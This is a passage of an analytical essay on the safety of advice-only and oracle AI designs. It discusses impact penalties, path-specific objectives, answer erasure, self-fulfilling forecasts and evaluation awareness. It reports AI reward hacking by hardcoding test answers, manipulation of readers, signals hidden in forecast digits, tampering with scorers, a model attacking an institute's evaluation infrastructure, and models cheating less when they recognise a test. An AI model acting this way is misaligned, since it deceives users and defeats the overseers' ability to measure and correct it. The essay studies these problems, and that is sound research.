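| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval the AI never cheated, but it also failed at the task most of the time. It could hardly push one box into the hole, so it had little chance to cheat by pushing in two. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version only once. Longer training might make the AI more useful or bring the cheating back.

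### A plan that only looks good

MONA does not prevent the AI from deceiving the overseer within a single step. The AI's entire reward may come from approval, so it has an incentive to make each step look as good as possible, whereas under erasure it gains nothing from impressing a reader. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that only listed the expected answer to every test. The designers had included a penalty for long programs, which removed the incentive to do this.

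Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to judge than long plans and can do less damage, as long as designers keep the steps small. They accept that a very capable AI's steps might have to be very short, and that nobody knows how short. For an advice-only system, the step is the whole message. A complete plan for the schools would be one enormous step, so the government would have to ask for it in parts that people could judge separately.

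A commenter on the blog post asked whether the AI would learn to take actions that impress its judges and achieve nothing. One of the authors replied with the example of an AI booking a restaurant table, where the overseer might carelessly approve a click on the wrong link but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. This reply is convincing when a mistake shows up on the next page, but in the school reform a mistake might not show up for 13 years. Another commenter suggested telling human judges to prefer a series of steps they can follow to a leap they can't, even if the leap is correct.

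## The view that the risk moves into the advice and its reader

Sceptics of advice-only systems expect the most valuable advice to be hard to check. A plan for reforming the schools, for example, is hard to test before anyone carries it out, and people may be unable to follow the reasoning of an adviser much cleverer than they are. Sceptics also argue that a plan can be dangerous because of how an AI found it, whoever carries it out. They argue too that no simple rule divides responsibility between an adviser and the person who acts. If so, a penalty on the AI's impact gives it a reason either to stop people from acting or to get them to act on its behalf.

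### A tool that only shows its plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked on the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the part of his critique about advice. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed a very capable AI would pursue goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

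Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with the expected intermediate results and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all software. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to maximise anything in the world, so he considered it a category error to say that the tool wants something.

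Yudkowsky replied that most software does not wait for approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because asking a person first isn't worth it. People now let AI act in the same way, as with the agent that cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class. But this objection is about what people will build, so Karnofsky could still be right that a tool is safer. He had already accepted that somebody might launch an agent to gain power, and thought the remedy was security against such people.

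### A search for plans that work

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is to the calculation that tools and agents both have to do. "Show someone a plan" is a short instruction in English, but a program that follows it has to infer what the user wants, predict the world, find good plans among far too many to examine, and explain the result. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a harmful plan, even if the program never carries out any plan itself.

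Suppose a tool scores a million plans for cutting a country's carbon emissions, and a hundred of them score above all the others because they would cause a deep recession. A plan drawn at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of these, but the top-scoring plan is certain to be one, even if no part of the program has harm as a goal.

A reader who recognises nine in ten harmful plans may not help much here. If the reader rejects each harmful plan they recognise and asks for the next one on the list, and each judgement is independent, the chance of rejecting all 100 harmful plans is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The same reader would remove most of the harm from an unranked set of plans. A reader who noticed the pattern and told the tool to avoid recessions would do much better, but the next shortcut might be harder to recognise.

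In a 2021 conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky made the point with an imaginary time machine. It has no mind or desires, and it emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If killing its builders leads to more paperclips, it emits an output that kills them. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from the strength of the search and the facts about what works. Putting a person in the middle makes no obvious difference. If an AI has designed a molecular machine, a laboratory would make the same thing whether the AI sent it the DNA sequence or a person read the sequence and typed it into an email.

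Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry about the erasure design. He said that an oracle's unrestricted search over consequences goes wrong by default in basically the same way as that of an AI that acts. So the design is safe only if all the engineering works, including the machine that scores the hidden answers, which a very capable AI might find a way to alter. Another participant objected that this describes AI safety as a whole. Turner answered that he looked for proposals that make the AI less likely to work against people in the first place, though he thought the erasure idea was worth exploring.

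These arguments apply most directly to requests for plans. To advise on how to reform schools, an AI system has to search for ways to bring about a result, which it does not have to do to forecast a comet's position.

### Asking the tool to explain itself

Karnofsky's tool is also supposed to make its reasoning clear. Yudkowsky gives the example of a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Users who ask why it would work may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds into the predicted shape.

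Designers could reward the tool for plans that users understand, but they would have to define a successful explanation. A commenter on the 2012 debate imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The tool can earn reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy if designers reward it for how accurate the user's beliefs turn out to be, or through a useful lie if they reward good outcomes instead.

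Yudkowsky did not say that any particular failure was certain, and he left open whether a system that only plans might be the best design. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he ruled out deliberate trickery. That distinction matters a great deal when the tool is planning a route across town, because an honest mistake wastes only a few minutes, but an honest mistake in plans for a machine that copies itself could be as bad as a trick.

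### Plans for imaginary situations

Ngo doubted that great ability has to come with a drive to achieve things. Part of the brain recognises objects without pursuing an outcome, and he asked why a planning system could not produce plans the same way. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) starts from the observation that AI has solved several of the field's grand challenges, such as chess, with far less general ability than people expected it to need.

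He then proposed a planner that receives a description of an imaginary situation and writes a plan that would work in it. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous. But its users could describe the real world and get a plan for it, so the planner would be about one line of code away from the kind of system people fear. Training on imaginary situations also might not produce a planner whose goals are limited to them.

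Ngo next suggested training the AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% could be lethal, because the AI needs to complete the thought of killing its operators only once. Ngo also suggested asking for a short outline, which leaves less room for hidden details. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a very safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" An outline is useful only if people could not have thought of it themselves, and an AI that can think of it must understand a great deal about how to change the world.

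Ngo's suggestions could still make harmful plans rarer. He and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how capable an AI has to be to help prevent a catastrophe. Ngo had in mind systems somewhat better than people at research, and Yudkowsky doubted that such systems could do enough.

### Powerful or checkable

In 2022 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. One reason is that no output people can check would be powerful enough to save the world. The list concerns what people can manage in time and on a first attempt. Yudkowsky does not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with a century of work and unlimited retries.

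He expects a few developers to have very capable AI for three months to two years before many others can build systems that destroy the world. He argues that someone must therefore use an early system to prevent this. If people already knew a plan that would work, they could carry it out now, so the AI's plan must rely on something they do not know. They therefore cannot work out all its consequences from what they do know.

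The last step is the weakest, because an answer can be hard to find and easy to check. Yudkowsky accepted this about mathematics. He told Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would drop other plans and work on that, but he knew of no such theorem. AI has since produced important machine-checkable proofs, including the Lean proof by OpenAI's AI that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. These proofs confirm that powerful answers can be checkable, but they do not stop a reckless developer.

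Ngo suggested tasks whose results people might be able to check. An AI could help monitor other AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without either suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. It could also demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to persuade governments to slow down. Engineers can take a monitoring device apart, and other laboratories can repeat a demonstration. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to find these suggestions too weak, and the two did not settle the question.

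Yudkowsky suspects that optimists switch examples without noticing. They imagine an AI adviser providing complete instructions for molecular factories when they judge its usefulness, but giving a mathematician a hint when they judge its safety. The factory instructions might run to megabytes, and no person could work out what all of them do.

Rohin Shah took a position between the two. He argued that a written plan could cause human extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out did not realise where it was leading. Requiring human decisions therefore raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. A commenter on his conversation with Ngo thought there must be some range of ability in which an AI can speed up safety research but cannot take over, although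 progress might cross that range very quickly. Shah's argument is convincing for plans slightly beyond what people could devise themselves. How much further it extends depends on how well people judge advice.

However, careful reading cannot prevent every failure. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might break out of its computer while still searching for a plan, before there is anything to read. The users might also ask for the wrong thing. If they request a cheap fusion generator, the design could work as they asked but also make it easy for anyone to build a bomb.

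### Who broke the vase

If readers cannot foresee where advice will lead, designers must decide whether the AI should be responsible for what readers do. In 2018, Turner tried to write a rule for this, starting with the example of a forest fire. A person might light it, persuade somebody else to light it, unintentionally provoke somebody into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, the fire would not have happened if the person had acted differently. An AI that could foresee everything would have no obvious place to draw a line between these cases.

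Write E(h, m) for the set of effects that follow when people do h and the machine does m, and 0 for doing nothing. If the machine makes a single choice, it can pay for

E(h, m) − E(h, 0)

The subtraction removes every effect that would have happened anyway. If the machine presses a button that destroys a city, the destroyed city appears only in the term to the left of the minus sign, so the machine is penalized for it.

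When choices repeat, people respond to what the machine does. Write h(m) for what they do after seeing it do m. If the comparison world contained people who had seen nothing, the machine would pay whenever somebody changed their mind. Turner therefore keeps their response the same on both sides:

E(h(m), m) − E(h(m), 0)

If a person sees the machine press its button and then presses another, the effects of the second button appear on both sides and cancel out.

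This fails when the machine's act makes the person's act possible. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left, where a person can reach it, and the person decides to break it. In the comparison world the vase has not moved, so the person cannot break it. The rule therefore penalizes the machine for the person's decision. This gives the machine a reason to keep people away from the vase, a fault Turner calls clinginess.

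Turner's final rule penalizes the machine at each turn for what its latest move adds to a world that already includes its earlier moves. By the time the person breaks the vase, it is within reach whether or not the machine does anything more, so the machine is not penalized. One refinement covers a machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. Stopping the machine halfway would break the vase, so Turner counts only effects that also happen when the machine completes its plan.

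A commenter worried that the rule would exempt too much from the penalty. A machine could put a vase on a conveyor belt that breaks it several turns later, and by then the vase would be on the belt in both worlds being compared. Turner answered that the simulations run on past each turn, so the machine would still be penalized once for what it had directly caused. His rule therefore has to treat a belt differently from a person. He assumed that the machine could identify everyone who makes choices and predict them perfectly, but he doubted that designers could reliably get it to identify them all.

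### At gunpoint

If the machine does not pay for people's choices, it can avoid the penalty by getting them to do the damage. This is scapegoating. Three ways of breaking the vase show the difficulty:

| What happens | AI answers for everything that follows | AI is exempt from people's choices | Who most people would blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI breaks the vase | AI pays | AI pays | The AI |
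| The AI makes a person break it at gunpoint | AI pays | AI pays nothing | The AI |
| The AI moves it and a person chooses to break it | AI pays | AI pays nothing | The person |

Neither rule distinguishes the threat from the free choice. Turner could not find a way to distinguish them without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and an impact penalty was meant to avoid such judgements.

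He thought a better rule might use something like the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among the participants by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. In its simplest form, this does not help with the vase. When the AI and the person are both necessary, whoever joins second adds the whole breakage, so each is responsible for half in both the threat and the free choice.

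One commenter doubted that penalizing the AI for people's reactions has to make it clingy, since stopping people from acting is also a large effect and the AI might prefer to avoid influencing them. Turner did not know how to count this effect without giving the AI a strong incentive to offset its other effects. The commenter's solution also has a serious drawback for an adviser, because an AI that avoids influencing the laser's crew will not send the coordinates.

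The more lenient rule applies to a single message sent through the exempt channel, so an AI that persuades the operators to hand over their telescopes is using the operators as scapegoats.

### Whether the choice was the reader's own

A natural defence of the lenient rule is that people are responsible for what they do with advice. In an online discussion of low-impact AI, someone asked whether "low impact" still means anything if people later use the results of an AI's experiments to build a dangerous system. One participant replied that it does, because by the end of the experiments the AI has not changed what people are able to achieve. If people then build a dangerous AI, the participant wrote, "that seems 'on us'".

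Another participant pointed out that this depends on how one describes people. If they are treated as free to do anything, advice takes no options away. But one could also describe them by what they are likely to do, which is what a planning AI would consider. Suppose reading a report raises the chance that a ministry closes its village schools from 2% to 95%. The ministry could still keep them open, so nothing has changed on the first description, but on the second the report almost determined the outcome.

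The defence is reasonable when people understood the results, had other options, and would have received the same results from any honest source. It is much weaker if the AI chose, from several accurate reports, the one that would lead to the closures. The ministry still made the decision and may deserve blame for it, but that does not undo the closures. Whether the AI chose its report for this reason depends on what it gains from the ministry's reaction, which designers may be able to change.

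### Leaving the reader out of the goal

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, describes how to leave delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, out of an AI's goal. The paper calls a part delicate if designers cannot easily say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm.

An AI that drafts school plans for a minister might be scored on the quality of the plan multiplied by the minister's willingness to accept it. In a causal diagram, one path of arrows runs from the AI's message through the plan's quality to the score, and another runs through the minister's willingness. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that such a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the AI's action through that thing to the AI's score. The second path therefore gives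 the AI a possible incentive to influence the minister's willingness.

The remedy is to erase the arrow from the message to the minister's willingness when calculating the score. Write a for the message, Z(a) for the minister's willingness after reading it, and ā for a default message. The ordinary score is

U(a, Z(a))

and the path-specific score is

U(a, Z(ā))

The AI receives the score it would have earned if its message had left the minister as willing as the default message would have. Suppose this default willingness is 0.5:

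| Message | Quality of plan | Minister's willingness afterwards | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weaker plan with flattery | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Under the ordinary score the AI flatters the minister. Under the path-specific score it sends the plain plan.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an AI that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific AI scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

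This partly solves Turner's dilemma. The AI has no reason to stop people from moving, so it is not clingy, and it gains nothing from making them move. But it also has no reason to help the person out of the river, since it has no preference about where they are.

The method restricts what designers can reward. If the AI scores points for a destroyed comet, it can earn them only by influencing the crew's decision to fire. Once the designers exclude that influence from the score, every message earns the same score, and the AI has no reason to send the right coordinates. The designers would have to reward it for the accuracy of the coordinates instead.

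Designers also need to estimate what the delicate part of the world would have been like under the default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments generally cannot measure this when effects build up over several steps. Designers can calculate it in a simulation, but for a real minister they would have to rely on assumptions.

### Influence without an incentive

Erasing the arrow changes only the AI's calculation, but the minister still reads the message and reacts to it. Suppose the AI finds a third plan, with a quality of 0.82, that happens to thrill the minister and raises willingness to 0.9. Its slightly higher quality gives it a path-specific score of 0.41, so the AI prefers it to the plain plan. The plan also makes the minister as willing as the flattery would have.

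Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found this kind of effect in a simulation of an article recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in the topics the service showed them. Ordinary training rewarded the service for making users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated those tastes as delicate but let the service gain from users' loyalty.

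Three versions of the path-specific method slowed the change in tastes with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a service that picked articles at random changed people's tastes somewhat, because people came to like what they saw. An accurate service changed tastes faster because it kept showing people the topics they already preferred.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in exactly the right places but survives clumsy handling. One harmful case is enough to show that something is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face competing attempts to persuade them. This is less reassuring for an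 adviser that most people consult, because it would no longer be just one of many influences.

Useful content can also have a harmful effect built into it. In another of their examples, the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them, so a service that selects articles only for interest radicalises the user without aiming to. Advice could work the same way if the plans that score best on quality also tend to make readers rely more on the AI.

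Conversely, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that an AI with an incentive to influence people may not act on it. It also warns that designers often cannot tell which boxes and arrows belong in the diagram for a real system. They cannot remove a route to the reader that they have left out of the diagram.

### Limiting the influence itself

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that most earlier work tried to remove every incentive to influence people. It studies the harder question of what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change and some influence on them may be legitimate. Advice is a clear case of legitimate influence, since a reader who learns nothing from it has wasted their time. Designers who treated all of a reader's beliefs as delicate would give the AI no credit for correcting a false one.

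*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the influence directly. It compares how a person's preferences are likely to develop with the AI and under a baseline policy, then limits both the total shift and the shift in a single step. For example, on a 100-point scale of support for school reform, the limits might be 10 points in total and 2 points per conversation. An AI that moved somebody by 2 points each time would reach the total limit after five conversations. Unlike a path-specific objective, these limits apply even when the AI has no motive for the shift.

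These limits also restrict impact, in this case on the reader, and somebody has to choose the baseline and the numbers. They cover preferences, so in principle an AI could still tell people any number of facts. But preferences are hard to observe, and *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing how people would act in a fixed situation instead. By that measure, giving the laser's crew correct coordinates could count as a very large influence on them, because they would otherwise have aimed somewhere else.

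## Whether the incentive to steer readers stays removed in practice

Unread-answer schemes assume that the AI gains nothing by influencing its reader. This holds for a real system only if erased answers stay unread and training produces a system that optimizes only for its score on the question it is answering.

### Asking again after an erasure

Users must not repeat a question after an erasure. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect that users will do so anyway, perhaps in different words, because users want all their questions answered.

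Alice could break the rule without noticing. If an erasure hides her share-price forecast, she might ask about the company's profits instead. Both forecasts depend on the system's beliefs about the company, so the profit forecast reveals much of the hidden one. Rubi and Johannes treat repeated questions as a special case of this connection between answers.

A stricter rule would forbid consulting any such AI for N days after an N-day forecast is erased, with insurance to compensate users. This is practical only if erasure is very rare. If each question has a 1% chance of erasure, someone who asks 100 one-year questions has about a 63% chance of at least one erasure, and so of a year without forecasts. If the chance per question is one in 100,000, the 63% falls to 0.1%.

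*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* removes the incentive to steer readers by erasing the AI's answers only in its planning model. The designers must still ensure that the people in that model don't look for the answer elsewhere.

### How much has to leak

Write λ for the share of erased cases in which people read the answer after all, or read one so similar that it has the same effect. In the earlier example, an honest answer scored 0.9 if nobody read it and 0.8 if people did, while a manipulative one scored 0.2 and 1.0. With a leak, their expected scores after an erasure are

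honest: 0.9(1 − λ) + 0.8λ = 0.9 − 0.1λ

manipulative: 0.2(1 − λ) + 1.0λ = 0.2 + 0.8λ

Manipulation wins only if λ is above 7/9, or about 78%.

This looks like a wide safety margin, but it comes entirely from the manipulative answer being so inaccurate when nobody reads it. If that answer also scored 0.9 unread, its expected score would be 0.9 + 0.1λ, and any leak at all would favour it:

| Share of erased answers that leak | Honest answer | Manipulative, 0.2 when unread | Manipulative, 0.9 when unread |
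|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.899 | 0.208 | 0.901 |
| 10% | 0.890 | 0.280 | 0.910 |
| 7/9 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.978 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In general, let d be the accuracy that manipulation costs when nobody reads the answer, and g the accuracy that it gains when people do. Manipulation wins if

λ > d / (d + g)

In the example d is 0.7 and g is 0.2. If d were only 0.002, a leak of 1% would be enough.

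The remaining risk is therefore in the parts of an answer that accuracy doesn't determine. Suppose the AI's best forecast of a share price is $50, but it answers $50.0037. If the price is equally likely to be $40 or $60, the extra digits raise the expected squared error only from 100 to about 100.00001. The two digits after the cents can carry any of 100 signals, perhaps to another AI that can decode them. Users can remove these digits by rounding the forecast to the nearest dollar.

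An essay can't be rounded the way a number can. If the AI has to predict what a group of experts would write, many different wordings will be about equally close to the experts' text, and some will be more persuasive than others. Even a small leak gives the AI a reason to prefer the persuasive ones, provided that it takes the leak into account or learns from cases where the leak increased its reward. So erasure gives much better protection when the answer is a number than when it is a long text.

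### Two companies and one chip price

Erasure can fail even when every user follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such an AI and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each AI answers as if nobody will read its own forecast but knows people will read the other company's.

Suppose a chip would cost $100 if nobody published a forecast. If people read a forecast of p dollars, they change their orders and the price becomes

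60 + 0.5p

If DeepMind's AI forecasts $100, the price will be $110 even if nobody sees OpenAI's forecast, so OpenAI's AI answers $110. But then DeepMind's AI should answer $115, and OpenAI's $117.50. The forecasts stop moving at $120 because that answer is self-consistent, meaning that the price will be $120 after people read the forecast and react to it.

A single AI would have given the same answer if users had read its forecast before scoring it. Neither company's AI has tried to push the price up, and each has honestly reported what it expects if nobody reads its own answer. This failure is fairly mild when there is only one self-consistent answer, as there is here. If buyers reacted more strongly, there could be two self-consistent answers, such as a low price in a calm market and a very high one after a rush to stockpile. Rubi and Johannes point out that the two AIs would in effect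 be searching for a self-consistent answer, and nothing ensures that they would find the better one.

Adding more AIs makes each erasure matter less, since hiding one forecast out of ten hardly changes what people know. Consequence-invariant training does not solve this problem for Bengio and colleagues' predictor, because their safety guarantee covers only a single predictor.

A commenter on Dai's post about erasure and machine learning suggested that the companies share one random draw. If each company independently erases 1% of its answers, then when one company's forecast is erased, people still read the other's 99% of the time. With a shared draw, both forecasts are erased together. This would work if every company that made relevant forecasts took part, but rivals would have to agree on when to leave their own customers without an answer.

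The designers could also have the AI predict a world without such systems. The AI has to imagine that nobody can build one, because if only this AI were missing, people who want an answer would build another. Rubi and Johannes do not know how to train for that, since no real case can supply the correct answer. They also find it hard to say which systems to exclude, because ordinary trading programs and human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions too. One reader proposed a world where such AIs exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, which would be closer to the real one.

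Another suggestion is to replace the AI, in the imagined world, with a simple program that always gives the same forecast. If that forecast were $100, the AI would predict $110 and stop there. The designers would need to choose the program themselves, because an AI that could influence the choice could influence its own answer.

### Messages from a later AI

An honest forecaster can also pass on someone else's manipulation. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, warn that a system trained to predict text may predict what another AI would write, perhaps without its users knowing.

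Researchers might ask a forecasting AI for the most popular essay on AI safety a year from now. If a hostile AI will be writing the popular essays by then, an accurate answer will be one of its essays, including anything written to persuade readers. This can happen even if the forecaster has no goal of its own. If it samples answers in proportion to their probability, and there is a 1% chance of such an AI, about one answer in 100 will be a hostile message. Dai raises a related danger. If the forecaster predicts that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will take control of its scoring, the best-scoring answer is whatever the new controller will reward.

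A chain of forecasts could carry a message back over much more than a year. The popular essays of 2027 might include forecasts of the essays of 2028, and so on, until a hostile AI in 2040 is writing for readers in 2026. The rule against consulting any forecasting AI after an erasure would prevent this. A one-year forecaster predicts the year after an erasure, and under the rule that year contains no further forecasts, so only a hostile AI that appears within that year could reach today's readers.

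Such an AI would also need a reason to write the message. It exists in the world where the answer was erased, so nobody there reads the forecast that copies its text. It would be writing to help a similar AI in a world it will never see. Whether it would do this depends on how it makes decisions, so this offers some reassurance but is a weak safeguard.

Hubinger and colleagues would try to make the system predict people instead, by describing circumstances in which a person must have written the text. But a predictor learns about the world only through its data, so users can specify that an essay carries a human author's name, but not that a human really wrote it. The threat is small when the system predicts next week's share price, and much larger when it produces the long texts that Dai and others wanted.

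### Answers chosen for the sake of later questions

Even without leaks, the scheme works only if the AI treats each question separately. An AI that optimized its total score across questions would have a reason to manipulate the people who read its answers.

For example, suppose a misleading answer lowers the AI's accuracy by 0.02 but leads Alice to ask easier questions, which raises its accuracy by 0.01 on each of the next 100. With a 1% chance of erasure, the AI expects to lose 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 on the present question. Alice has a 99% chance of reading the answer, so the AI expects to gain 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0099 on the later ones. Misleading her therefore raises its total expected reward, even though it gets no reward for any answer she reads.

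Rubi and Johannes add that how the AI would manipulate people depends on the objective it had learned. An AI that maximised its total accuracy would encourage people to ask many easy questions in quick succession, while one that minimised its total error would try to stop people from asking anything.

Whether training produces such an AI depends partly on the method. The usual method adjusts a system to reduce its error on each scored case. Giving less accurate answers now to get easier questions later would increase that error, so the adjustments should remove any tendency to do so. A commenter on Dai's post described a different method, which leaves the system unchanged after a success and replaces its settings at random after a failure. Settings that keep succeeding last longest, and influencing future questions is one way to keep succeeding.

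Another participant feared that the usual method could have the same result, because an AI that cares about the future in general may be simpler than one that stops caring at the end of each question. One reader of Rubi and Johannes thought forecasters would obviously treat questions separately by default. The reply was that this is more likely than not, but nothing in training specifically encourages it and nobody can yet test for it. Another reader was working on a test, though only for one definition of treating questions separately.

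Making an AI care about only a single question might also fail to remove the incentive. If many copies of an AI reason alike, each might conclude that the others will do whatever it does. It could then accept a slightly worse score on its own question as part of a policy that makes every copy's questions easier. An AI that considers only the effects of its own answer would not do this. But the two kinds of AI could answer identically throughout training, so Rubi and Johannes can only hope that training produces the safer kind.

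### Tampering with the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI cannot manipulate the machine that scores it. Dai at first thought that a very simple scoring program would guarantee this. Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical computer, and that making this computer impossible to hack is as hard as building a perfect box for the AI.

The exchange led Dai to distinguish between two goals that training could produce. Suppose the AI forecasts $47 and the price turns out to be $50, a squared error of 9. An AI that wants its real error to be small can only try to forecast better next time. An AI that wants its recorded error to be small could also change the 9 to a zero. The two behave identically in every training case that offers no chance to tamper, so the designers cannot tell from the scores which one they have.

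Dai then noticed that the first of these goals is not safe either, because an AI can reduce its real error by changing the share price. The designers need an AI that tries to forecast the price accurately but acts as if it had no influence over it, even when it does. Dai called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and concluded that producing one was harder than it had seemed.

Training might still produce a harmless forecaster. Tampering would set the recorded error to zero, and the system would then receive no further adjustments, so ordinary training does little to reinforce tampering. Rubi and Johannes also argue that honest reporting is simpler. Every forecaster has to work out how likely the outcomes are, but one that aims for a high score must then work out what to report. In training the honest report always scores best, so this extra step gains nothing. Hubinger and colleagues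 expect prediction to be the easiest goal to instil, for a similar reason.

These arguments concern what training favours, and they do not rule out a system that has picked up the habit elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a model given a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to pass. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. It set off a security alert but did no damage. The case shows that a current AI may attack the test itself when it cannot succeed honestly. However, this model was an agent with internet access, and a system that can only return a number would have far fewer ways to attempt this.

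### The price of rare erasures

Several remedies require erasure to be rare, but the AI learns only from erased cases. If people ask 10,000 one-year questions annually and erase 1% of the answers, the AI gets 100 scored cases a year, each a year late. If they erase one answer in 100,000, which is rare enough that users could accept not asking for a year, it gets one scored case every ten years.

Most of the training would therefore have to use historical records. Rubi and Johannes explain that these are not a full substitute, because no outcome in them depended on the AI's forecast. A system that predicts the world as it will be after people read its answer fits the records exactly as well as one that predicts the world as it would be if no one read it. The two give different forecasts only when people are likely to react. The erased cases correct a system that has learned to include people's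 reactions in its forecast, but with one such case every ten years, this correction would hardly ever happen.

The world also changes while the AI waits for its next scored case. Dai warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly, possibly harmfully, while it adjusts. People can more easily do without answers to short-term questions, so the designers could erase more of those and hope that what the AI learns from them also holds for long-term questions.

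### Choosing the test after the answer

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the most effective way to address worries about hidden goals, which is to select training cases only after the model has answered. Developers usually write test cases, and a model may notice that these differ from real requests. With this method, nothing in a request can reveal whether it will be selected, because the selection happens later.

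Suppose a model is honest whenever it thinks it is probably being tested. If artificial tests are easy to recognise, it might estimate a 95% chance of a test when it faces one and a 2% chance in ordinary use, so it passes every test and misleads its real users. If 1% of its answers are instead chosen at random for scoring after it has given them, its best estimate of the chance that any answer will be scored is 1%. It will then mislead as often in the scored answers as in the rest, and the scores will reflect this.

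This has become more important as models have become better at recognising tests:

- *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use well above chance, even after the researchers removed explicit signs of a test.
- Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could read from the internal activity of all six models they examined whether the model was facing a test. Their best measure scored above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
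- *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions".

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few remarks in models' written reasoning about suspecting a test, and treats the count as a lower limit. Anthropic therefore also examines what happens inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that we can't tell from this figure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

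Knowing what a safety test measures seems to affect a model's behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. An accurate description of the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and a false description changed it in the opposite direction.

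*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) includes a test in which a model could cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Results like these make a good score on an artificial test much weaker evidence about ordinary use. Under random selection, an advice-only system would gain nothing from knowing that its designers were measuring accuracy, because it would have to be accurate every time.

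A model may also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Choosing at random which answers to score ensures that behaviour resulting from such a belief is as common in the scored answers as in the rest, but it does not correct the belief.

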